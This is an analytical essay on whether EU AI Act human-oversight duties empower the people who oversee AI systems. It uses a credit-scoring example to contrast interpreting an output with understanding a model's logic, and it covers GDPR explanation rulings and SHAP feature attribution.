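# Whether human-oversight requirements empower the users of AI systems, and the difference between interpreting an output and understanding the logic behind it

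## What the oversight requirements say and why they are said to empower users

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means assigning people to monitor it in use and intervene to prevent or reduce harm. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires such oversight for high-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest design duties because they can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Some legal scholars call the requirement user-empowering because it is meant to give the people who work with an AI system the means to understand its outputs and overrule them. Two common objections are that people tend to follow automated advice even when it is wrong, and that a person can read an output correctly without knowing how the system produced it.

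The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan among the high-risk uses of AI. Suppose a software company develops a system that scores loan applications and sells it to a bank under the company's own name. The company is the provider. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. A loan officer at the bank is the overseer because she looks at each score before the bank answers the applicant and may set the score aside. The applicant is the affected person.

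Suppose a credit-scoring system gives a loan applicant 41 points out of 100, and the bank's cut-off is 50. From the provider's instructions, the loan officer knows that a lower score means a higher risk of default, that about one in six applicants with scores near 41 fail to repay, and that the score is less reliable for people with short credit histories. The system has output interpretability, meaning that she can tell what the score means and how to use it. She may still not know whether the 41 comes from a missed card payment, the applicant's line of work or a mistyped income, or whether correcting the income would raise the score to 45 or to 70. For that she would need transparency of the underlying logic, which means that a person can know how the system turns inputs into outputs well enough to predict what it would do in other cases.

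The loan officer over-relies on the system if she refuses the applicant because of a score she should have rejected, and under-relies on it if she sets aside a correct score and the bank lends to someone who then defaults. Appropriate reliance means accepting the correct outputs and rejecting the wrong ones. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough scrutiny, including when it is wrong. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that it is especially likely with systems that usually work well, because it is then reasonable to turn one's attention to other tasks.

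### The text of the requirements

The central provision is Article 14. The version of 27 July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, first requires high-risk systems to be designed with suitable interface tools and other features that let people oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether the system is used as intended or misused in foreseeable ways. It is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

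The measures must fit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its context. The provider builds some of them into the product, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. In the bank's case, the provider could build in an on-screen warning that an applicant's data look unlike the training data, and the bank could have a senior colleague re-read every tenth refusal.

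Paragraph 4 lists five things the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues take that phrase to mean that not every high-risk system needs every measure in full, so someone has to decide case by case what each system needs.

Point (a) is about the system as a whole. The overseer must be able to properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that she can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The loan officer would need to know, for instance, that the model's training data included few self-employed applicants, and she would need a way to notice if refusals doubled in a week. The Commission's 2021 draft was stricter and required that the overseer be able to "fully understand" the capacities and limitations. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson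 and Schafer (2023) thought this surely impossible for black-box models, whose inner workings people cannot follow. The final wording requires only that she be able to "properly" understand the "relevant" capacities and limitations.

Point (b) concerns automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output. The overseer must be able to "remain aware" of this tendency, particularly where the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision, as the credit score does. This requirement is weak, since a paragraph in the manual might satisfy it whether or not it changes what anyone does. Article 14 also has no matching provision on under-reliance. Sterz and colleagues find point (b) out of place among more technical provisions, because automation bias is only one of many psychological influences on an overseer, including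 hindsight bias, exhaustion and motivation.

Point (c) matters most for the empowerment argument. The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". Gyevnar and colleagues read this as a reference to explainable AI, the field that builds methods for explaining what models do, and therefore as a requirement for explanations after a decision. The wording seems to allow a weaker reading too. "For example" and "available" leave open whether a provider must supply any such tool, and the requirement is to interpret the output. A loan officer who knows what a score of 41 means, how often similar scores prove wrong and for which applicants arguably meets point (c), even if she knows nothing about how the system arrived at that score.

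Points (d) and (e) concern action rather than understanding. Under (d), the overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under (e), she must be able to intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state, through a "stop" button or something similar. At the bank, she could use (d) to override the score of the single applicant with 41 points, and (e) to halt the system on a morning when every score comes out below 20.

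Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can seriously harm a person, and police and border authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could remove much of the rule's protection. The Act has no two-person rule for credit scoring, so one loan officer is enough.

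Article 13 supplies the information that Article 14 depends on. Its first paragraph, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires a high-risk system's operation to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The type and degree of transparency must also allow the provider and deployer to meet their own legal obligations. The provider must supply instructions for use that cover, among other things, the system's intended purpose, expected accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight measures. The instructions must also describe the system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", meaning if it has any. This wording does not seem to require providers to build a system that can explain its output.

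Under Article 26(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank could not lawfully give the job to a trainee who has no authority to overturn a score. Paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when they implement the provider's measures. Paragraph 5 requires them to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, and to suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that it presents a risk. A financial institution fulfils the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. The bank must also tell the applicant that it uses a high-risk system in her case, but other provisions determine whether she can demand an explanation.

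These requirements do not bind the bank yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in Article 113 of the Act. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III, which lists high-risk uses including credit scoring, hiring and policing. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which concerns AI in products with their own EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original August 2026 date for Annex III systems, which some news items from 2026 still give. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names credit assessment among the uses for which the requirements were delayed. The legislators said they changed the dates because technical standards,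 national supervisory structures and the arrangements for checking conformity were all behind schedule.

The amending regulation makes two other changes that affect the loan officer. First, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that installs its scoring system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore remain exempt from Article 14 for as long as it keeps the system. Second, providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, whereas before they had to ensure a sufficient level of it. Article 26 still separately requires deployers to choose trained overseers.

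### How empowerment entered the debate

The word "empower" does not occur in Articles 13, 14 or 26. It goes back to the guidelines that the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body to the Commission, presented on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page lists human agency and oversight as the first of seven requirements. It says that AI systems "should empower human beings" by allowing them to make informed decisions and by fostering their fundamental rights. The next sentence begins "At the same time" and calls for proper oversight mechanisms, so empowerment and oversight were two demands under one heading. The guidelines called for AI to empower people in general, and the idea that a duty of oversight empowers the overseer came later.

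The legislators left the link to autonomy out of the Act's operative text. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, observe that the guidelines connected human oversight with human autonomy, as much of the scholarly literature does, whereas the main purpose of oversight under the Act is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A court deciding whether a bank's oversight was effective would presumably consider those risks, not whether the loan officer felt more in command of her work.

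The term "user-empowering" comes from Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), who asked in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* what a measure of explainability would have to capture under the draft Act. Reading its provisions together, they found two purposes for transparency. User-empowering transparency lets users operate a system correctly and intervene. They found this purpose in the first sentence of Article 13(1), on interpreting the output, and in the points of Article 14 on correct interpretation and overriding. Compliance-oriented transparency lets providers and authorities check that a system meets the legal requirements. They found this purpose in the second sentence of Article 13(1) and in the technical documentation, which under Annex IV of the draft had to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms".

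These provisions separate interpreting an output from understanding the logic behind it. The description of the logic goes into a file for the provider's own assessment and for the authorities, while the loan officer gets instructions for use and an output she can interpret. On the face of the text, then, the transparency that scholars call empowering gives her less information about how the system works than the file contains.

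Sovrano and colleagues did see one place where the purposes overlapped. Article 29(4) of the draft obliged users to suspend a system when a risk was likely to arise. In their view, this presupposed that users could understand the system's working in real time and foresee its outputs, which would come close to transparency of the underlying logic. The corresponding duty, now in Article 26(5), does not obviously require that much understanding. A bank can have reason to suspect a risk because forty refused applicants from one district have complained, even if nobody at the bank can predict a single score. Sovrano and colleagues also chose a literal reading because there was no case law and little scholarship at the time. Their label describes the purpose of certain provisions and is not evidence that any user has gained power from them.

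Gyevnar and colleagues adopted the distinction two years later. They argued that the law treats transparency as a means to other ends, such as accountability and the protection of rights, while computer scientists tend to treat it as a property of an algorithm and an end in itself. They thought users should aim to understand a system's limitations with respect to its intended purpose, so that they rely on it neither too much nor too little. But they expected compliance-oriented transparency to prevail over the empowering kind in practice. Companies that follow the European technical standards are presumed to conform to the law, and industry has much influence in the bodies that write those standards, so these bodies are likely to favour transparency that serves compliance. Gyevnar and colleagues gave no data for this prediction, though the incentive they describe is plain enough.

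The word "user" is easy to misread in all these texts from 2021 to 2023. The draft Act used it for the organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, which in the running case is the bank. Sterz and colleagues recount that the European Parliament proposed "deployer" instead, to prevent confusion with the end user, and that the final Act adopted the change. In the draft's vocabulary, "the Act empowers users" therefore meant that it empowers banks, hospitals, employers and police forces. When discussing Article 14, Sovrano and colleagues shifted from the organisation to the person who supervises the system, and wrote of putting "him or her" in a position to override it. Neither meaning covers the loan applicant. Organisations act through people, but the interests of the two can differ. A bank gains power over its supplier when it receives good documentation, while its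 loan officer gains something only if the bank passes the documentation on and leaves her time to use it.

### The argument as a chain of premises

Set out in steps, the case for calling the oversight requirements empowering runs roughly as follows:

1. The design of a high-risk system makes its output interpretable to the overseer.
2. An overseer who can interpret the output judges better whether it is right in the case at hand.
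3. The overseer has the means and the authority to act on that judgement.
4. Therefore wrong outputs do less harm, and human agency grows.

Legislation can largely secure two of these steps. A regulator can check whether a system comes with usable instructions and an override function, and whether the bank's rules let the loan officer use the override. Legislation cannot guarantee that interpretable outputs lead to better judgement, because that depends on how people behave when they use the system. Experiments on automation bias are needed to establish how far interpretable outputs improve judgement.

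The conclusion also depends on more than catching errors. Suppose the system scores 1,000 applicants and gets 100 of them wrong. The loan officer rejects 60 of the 100 wrong scores, which sounds creditable, and also rejects 90 of the 900 correct ones. The bank now makes 40 + 90 = 130 wrong decisions, where blind obedience to the system would have produced 100. More generally, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and *b* the share of correct outputs that she rejects. If each rejection reverses a yes-or-no decision, her review lowers the number of errors only when

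*e* × *a* > (1 − *e*) × *b*.

If one output in ten is wrong, *a* has to be more than nine times as large as *b*. If one in a hundred is wrong, it has to be more than ninety-nine times as large. The better the system, the more selective the overseer must be to improve on it, so appropriate reliance, not the frequency of overrides, is the standard for judging whether the argument works. The calculation treats a wrongful refusal and a bad loan as equally serious, though a bank or an applicant might well weigh them differently.

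Oversight can also reduce harm without increasing agency, and vice versa. A loan officer who approves every output of an excellent system lets through few errors but exercises no judgement. If the officer overrides the system freely, they exercise much more judgement but may harm applicants. Article 14 states only the aim of reducing risk, so anyone who argues that it empowers users has to show separately that it increases agency and specify whose agency it increases.

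### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, asked when oversight succeeds in reducing risk. They argue that the overseer must have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, all at once. Each comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone with what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that colleagues ignore by default. Article 14 is firmest on causal power, with the override in point (d) and the stop function in point (e), and Article 26 adds that overseers must have authority. A loan officer who can override the system, but whose overrides the bank's credit committee routinely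 reverses, would lack causal power.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about one's situation to see that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. Points (a) and (c) serve this condition, as do the competence and training that Article 26 requires. Sterz and colleagues identify two separate design features that also help. One is the interpretability of inputs and outputs, which means presenting them so that people can readily grasp them. The other is the understandability of the system, for example through inherently transparent algorithms or what-if analyses that show how an output would change with different data. Article 14 clearly covers the presentation of outputs, but it covers understandability only in part, through "capacities and limitations". Sterz and colleagues also note that its list in paragraph 4 does not mention the system's input. That omission would matter at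 the bank if a mistyped income had caused the applicant's score of 41 points, because the loan officer could interpret the score perfectly and still miss the error.

Self-control is the capacity to choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does a job too dull for any normal person to concentrate on. Sterz and colleagues find this condition reflected in the powers to override and to stop, and in the point on automation bias. That reading seems generous, because permission to override does little for a loan officer who has to clear two hundred files a day. Corrêa and colleagues list lack of time among the standing objections to human oversight, along with over-reliance and lack of the knowledge needed to challenge a recommendation. The Act addresses workload, if at all, only through the word "support" in Article 26.

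Sterz and colleagues find little direct equivalent in the law for one of their conditions, fitting intentions. This condition requires the overseer to want to reduce risk while giving due weight to the other interests at stake. The gap is understandable because legislators mostly regulate conduct, not motives. They suggest that the Act's heavy penalties encourage people to comply, but those penalties fall on operators, such as the provider and the bank, and affect an employee only through how her employer responds to them.

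Their account also separates being morally responsible from taking the blame. They define an overseer with causal power, epistemic access and self-control as morally responsible for reducing the risk, and one who also has fitting intentions as effective. So a loan officer who could not have known that a score was wrong bears no moral responsibility for letting it through, though the bank may still hold her accountable. Corrêa and colleagues describe allocating accountability as one reason to have human overseers, since an AI system cannot be liable. Overseers who serve that function may feel more exposed to blame than empowered.

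Ordinary organisational pressures can also distort an overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who must guard against unfairness in a hiring system but also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict when correcting the unfairness means inviting someone with a lower ranking. A loan officer whose bonus depends on a low default rate faces a similar conflict, since any loan she grants by overturning a refusal might default and count against her. If she must also write a report when she overrides the system but not when she accepts its score, Sterz and colleagues would expect her to let some doubtful scores stand. Article 26(3) leaves bonuses and reporting forms to the bank, as part of how it organises its own resources and activities.

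## What different people are entitled to know about a decision

A loan officer thinking of overturning a refusal and an applicant who wants to contest it both need information about the score of 41, but not necessarily the same information. Suppose the system starts every applicant at 70 points, then takes off 14 for each payment missed in the past two years and 15 if the credit history is shorter than three years. This applicant has missed one payment and has a short history, so she gets 70 − 14 − 15 = 41.

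A person could understand three separate things here. The first is what the score means for the risk of default and for the bank's cut-off of 50. The second is why this applicant got 41. She missed a payment, and without that she would have had 55 points and passed. The third is the rule the system uses to score anyone. A person needs the rule to work out that an applicant with two missed payments and a long history gets 42, because the explanation of this applicant's score doesn't show whether a second missed payment takes off as many points as the first.

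Output interpretability means knowing what a score means, while transparency of the underlying logic means knowing the rule that produces it. The reasons for a single score are part of that logic, but too small a part to predict other cases. Knowing the rule also does not guarantee knowing what a score means or the reasons for it. A person given the full formula of a real system, with hundreds of variables, may be unable to work out why one applicant failed.

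EU law splits the rules on what people are entitled to know about a decision between the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018.

| Provision | Who gets the information | What the score means | Why this person got it | How the system scores anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | Yes | Only if the system has a feature for this | No |
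| AI Act, Annex IV | The provider's file, for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes, as "general logic" |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The affected person | Yes | Yes, if the decision counts as automated | In outline at most |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person | Probably | Arguable | No |

### What the bank gets and what stays in the provider's file

Article 13(3), as the European Commission reproduces it, lists what the instructions for use must contain. Point (b)(vii), the item closest to the loan officer's daily work, requires, "where applicable", information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The qualifier is odd, because Article 13(1) requires without exception that deployers be able to interpret the output. Perhaps the legislators had in mind outputs that need no explanation. A provider could hardly rely on the qualifier to sell the bank a score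 without explaining what it means.

The words "where applicable" matter more in point (b)(iv), which covers the system's ability to explain its output. If the system can list the three factors that lowered a score most, the provider has to mention this in the manual. If it cannot, the provider has nothing to describe and does not breach this point.

Other items on the list concern how well the system works, such as the circumstances that affect its accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups and the specifications for input data. This information can be more useful to an overseer than the system's logic. For example, a loan officer who learns that the score is wrong twice as often for people with short credit histories has good reason to look harder at an applicant with a short history, even if she doesn't know how the system treats credit history.

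Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the provider's technical documentation must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and their assumptions, what the system optimises for, and the relevance of the different parameters. The documentation must also include the instructions for use, but Article 13 does not require those instructions to contain the rest of the documentation. An inspector could therefore read that payment history counts for more than occupation, while the loan officer who uses the system every day has no right to be told. Even the inspector may not be able to predict a score. A provider could describe a large neural network's architecture and training objective in good faith, but nobody could calculate a given applicant's score from that description.

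### When a score counts as a decision

The applicant's strongest claim comes from the GDPR. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can ask the controller, the organisation that determines how and why to use her data, whether it makes automated decisions about her. She can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing for her, at least when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, as described in Article 22(1).

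The word "solely" creates a difficulty when a credit agency calculates a score and a bank employee then signs the refusal, because the agency can argue that it decided nothing and the bank can argue that a person decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this in case C-634/21, SCHUFA. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that supplies credit scores. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection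 commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

The Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether calculating such a score is already an automated decision under Article 22(1) when another company "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that it is. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. The GDPR therefore prohibits such scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

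The CJEU also gave a practical reason for its broad reading. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for the logic behind the score, and the bank "generally does not have it". A bank without that information cannot explain the score to the applicant or to its own loan officer, which also matters for the empowerment argument.

Unlike SCHUFA's customers, the bank in the running case operates the scoring system itself, so it both produces the score and takes the decision. The CJEU did not rule on that arrangement, but its reasoning would seem to apply if the loan officers follow the score in almost every case, since their approval then changes little. If they often overturn scores after properly reviewing the file, the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing, so good human oversight deprives the applicant of her strongest claim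 to information about the logic.

### What explaining the logic requires

SCHUFA settled when the right applies but not how much a company must explain. That question came before the CJEU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, which began in Vienna. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting". The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret relieved it of any duty to tell her more, and lost in October 2019.

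The ruling became final, but CK received nothing more, because the city authority responsible for enforcing it decided that the company had already done enough. She challenged this decision before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which found clear signs that the company's information was wrong. According to that information, her credit standing was very good, but the actual profile classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by the court thought that she needed the data used about her, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have had to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Together, these disclosures would have come close to making the underlying logic transparent.

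The CJEU had to decide whether CK could demand an exhaustive explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied. On 27 February 2025 it held that she has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the company used her data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because a person could not readily understand either. The company must give an explanation even if the calculation is complex. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the Vienna court might find it sufficient for the company to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

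In the running case, it might therefore be enough to tell the applicant that she would have scored 55 without the missed payment. She would learn why she failed, but not how the system scores applicants in general. The CJEU gave CK less information than the expert wanted, though probably in a form that more people could use. It also pointed out that checking the accuracy of the data falls under the general right of access at the start of Article 15(1), so an applicant can discover a mistyped income by asking for a copy of her data, whether or not the decision was automated.

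If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, the CJEU requires it to give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule where it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this. CK may still receive only part of the information, and then an official or a judge could compare the company's explanation with its real calculation, but she could not.

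### Decisions that a person takes with a score in hand

Article 86 of the AI Act covers many of the decisions that the word "solely" excludes under the GDPR. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right belongs to anyone subject to a decision that the deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right still applies when a loan officer is carefully involved in the decision, whereas the GDPR's might not.

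The right is to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A bank might answer that the score carried most weight, that it normally refuses applicants below 50, and that the loan officer saw no reason to make an exception. This explains the decision and what the score means, but not why the applicant scored 41. She could reply that if the score was the main element, a meaningful explanation has to include the reasons for that score. The wording supports either reading, and the courts will have to decide between them.

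Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the article may have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. The first reason seems weaker where a human overseer really decides, since the GDPR right is least certain in those cases. Under the Act's original timetable, still shown on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, the right was to apply from 2 August 2026. Even if an applicant can rely on it before the design duties for credit scoring begin in December 2027, her bank may have little information from the provider to use in answering her.

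### Pending changes to the GDPR

The GDPR rights in these two rulings had not changed by late 2026, although the Commission wants to amend them. Its proposals are in the data part of the Digital Omnibus, which is still under negotiation. Only the part on the AI Act has been in force since July (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the Commission's text would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Under that text, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the same decision. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted planned limits on access requests from people who exploit GDPR rights for purposes other than protecting their data. An applicant who asked about the logic in order to prepare a lawsuit over the loan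 might then have to defend her motives.

The member states were less keen on the change to Article 22, and their first draft compromise appeared to remove it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that they had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and negotiations between the institutions will follow.

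### Whether Article 13 requires explanations

For overseers, the main dispute is whether Article 13 covers the reasons for an output as well as its meaning. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, thought that the 2021 draft mostly did not. They read it as requiring providers to make outputs interpretable, but not to make the processing of the data entirely traceable. They pointed to a recital, an explanatory passage without binding force, that called for transparency only to a "certain degree" and expected documentation and instructions to supply it. They also argued that requiring full traceability would rule out black-box models in high-risk fields, including medical devices, and might hold back useful systems even where other safeguards would be enough. But they thought the duty did extend to how the system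 works overall and how it comes to an output.

Gyevnar and colleagues found more explainability requirements in the draft. They treated the instructions for use as a form of explanation given in advance. They based the duty to explain outputs after a decision mainly on Article 14, but wrote only that the provisions "seem to" impose it. Part of the disagreement is over the word "explainability", which Gyevnar and colleagues apply to manuals and Bordt and colleagues reserve for explanations as computer scientists understand them.

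The final wording favours Bordt and colleagues on substance. The sentence about interpreting the output stayed almost unchanged. The legislators then added the item on capabilities for explaining outputs, but qualified it with "where applicable" in point (b)(iv), which would be superfluous if every high-risk system had to explain its outputs. Where they wanted someone to receive the general logic or an explanation of a decision, they wrote that into Annex IV and Article 86.

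The Act does not clearly oblige the provider to equip a bank to answer an applicant's questions. Article 13(1) ties the degree of transparency to duties "set out in Section 3" of the chapter on high-risk systems, while the applicant's right to an explanation comes from Article 86, in another chapter. There is still some support for reading the Act as imposing this obligation. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions to describe the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs, without the qualifier "where applicable", and for a complicated model an explanation tool may be the obvious measure. A bank that owes applicants explanations also needs material for them. Because the text is unclear, a prudent bank would write the obligation into its purchase contract.

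An applicant facing an automated decision can demand an account of how her data led to her score. Oddly, the loan officer, whom the oversight requirements supposedly empower, can count only on being able to interpret the score.

### Whether an explanation gives people anything to act on

It is less clear how much the applicant gains from her stronger position. The technology law scholars Edwards and Veale, quoted by Bordt and colleagues, warned that the search for an enforceable right to explanation might "at worst nurture a new kind of transparency fallacy". As Gyevnar and colleagues summarise the danger, the law may tolerate poor automated decisions as long as the affected person gets some explanation, even one she cannot use to challenge the result. Edwards and Veale preferred measures aimed at better decisions, such as the data protection impact assessments that organisations carry out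 before risky processing.

CK's case offers some support for this. She won a final ruling in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what the company had to tell her. Most people who were refused a €10 phone contract would have gone to another operator long before then.

The usual reply is that explanation serves the right to contest. Gyevnar and colleagues cite Bayamlıoğlu, who argues that the right in Article 22(3) to contest an automated decision should come first, so that lawyers judge any form of transparency by how much it helps people use that right. They also cite Kaminski, who sees a clear link between individualised transparency and the individual rights to contest, correct and erase, which depend on it. The CJEU similarly held that the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to let people express their point of view on an automated decision and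 contest it. A manual for businesses on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) describes the Article 86 explanation as often the precondition for claiming compensation or going to court.

The reply works better for some applicants than for others. If the missed payment never happened, the explanation shows the applicant which record to correct, and her score rises to 55. If the system had counted her ethnic origin, the explanation could give her grounds for a discrimination claim. But if she did miss the payment and her credit history really is short, she can contest the refusal but has few grounds for doing so. She can only wait until the missed payment passes out of the two-year window or her credit history reaches three years, either of which would lift her score above 50. Knowing this is useful but falls well short of a remedy, so Edwards and Veale seem largely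 right in her case.

All of these uses depend on the explanation being true. Bordt and colleagues contrast a company that helps doctors use a diagnostic system, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, with a bank that has refused a loan. The bank knows that the applicant may use its explanation against it, so it has little reason to be candid. CK could see a contradiction, because Dun & Bradstreet's information showed that her credit standing was very good after the operator had refused her for the opposite reason. An applicant who receives a plausible but inaccurate explanation has no such sign that it is wrong.

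## What an explanation of one output reveals about the logic

A provider that wants to give the loan officer more than a score and a manual will probably add a tool that explains individual scores. Even if the explanations are true, how much she can learn from them about the underlying logic depends on the model and the kind of explanation.

### Transparent models and post-hoc explanations

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) sorted the different things researchers meant by "interpretability" into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. A model is transparent if a person can understand how it works. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output that a separate method produces afterwards, such as a list of the factors that counted most. It leaves the model as complicated as before. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), post-hoc explanations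 aim to show how a model behaved and why, not how it functions.

Lipton's strictest form of transparency is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. The rule behind the applicant's 41 points (70, minus 14 for each missed payment and 15 for a short credit history) easily meets this standard, since the loan officer could do the sum in her head. A weaker form, decomposability, requires only that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Lipton also lists algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure, for example whether engineers can prove that it will settle on a single solution. This form of transparency would hardly help a loan officer, who needs to know what the finished model does.

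No type of model is transparent by nature. Lipton pointed out that a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a readable model can be misleading, because the weight on one factor can depend on which others are included. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Human decisions are opaque too, since a loan officer can give reasons for a refusal but nobody can trace the steps her brain took to reach it.

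### How feature attribution works

Feature attribution, a common kind of post-hoc explanation, divides an output among the input features, such as income or missed payments. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Legal requirements create demand for such methods. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) notes that lenders in the United States must give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, and may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low.

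SHAP borrows from game theory a rule for sharing out winnings among players who earned them together. The players here are the features, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's output and the average output. For any set of features *J*, let *v*(*J*) be the average output when the features in *J* keep the applicant's values and all the others vary as they do in a comparison group. With *d* features in total, the SHAP value of feature *j* is

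Φⱼ = Σ [ |*J*|! × (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*J* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*J*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *J* that does not contain *j*. In words, one fixes the applicant's features one at a time, in every possible order, notes how far the average output moves when feature *j* joins, and takes the mean of those movements.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output by adding up feature effects, only Shapley values have three properties. The contributions add up exactly to the output, a missing feature contributes nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes in a way that makes that feature count for more. The proof establishes how to divide the output among the features, but a person may still be unable to infer the model's rule from the contributions.

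Even for a simple system, the shares are easy to misread. Suppose the bank's applicants have missed half a payment on average and 40 per cent have short histories. The average score is then 70 − 7 − 6 = 57, and the applicant with 41 points is 16 below it. SHAP attributes −7 to her missed payment and −9 to her short history. A loan officer might conclude that she would have scored 7 points more without the missed payment, but the true figure is 14. SHAP gives −7 because it compares her with the average applicant, who has missed half a payment, rather than with someone who has missed none.

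### Two models with the same explanation

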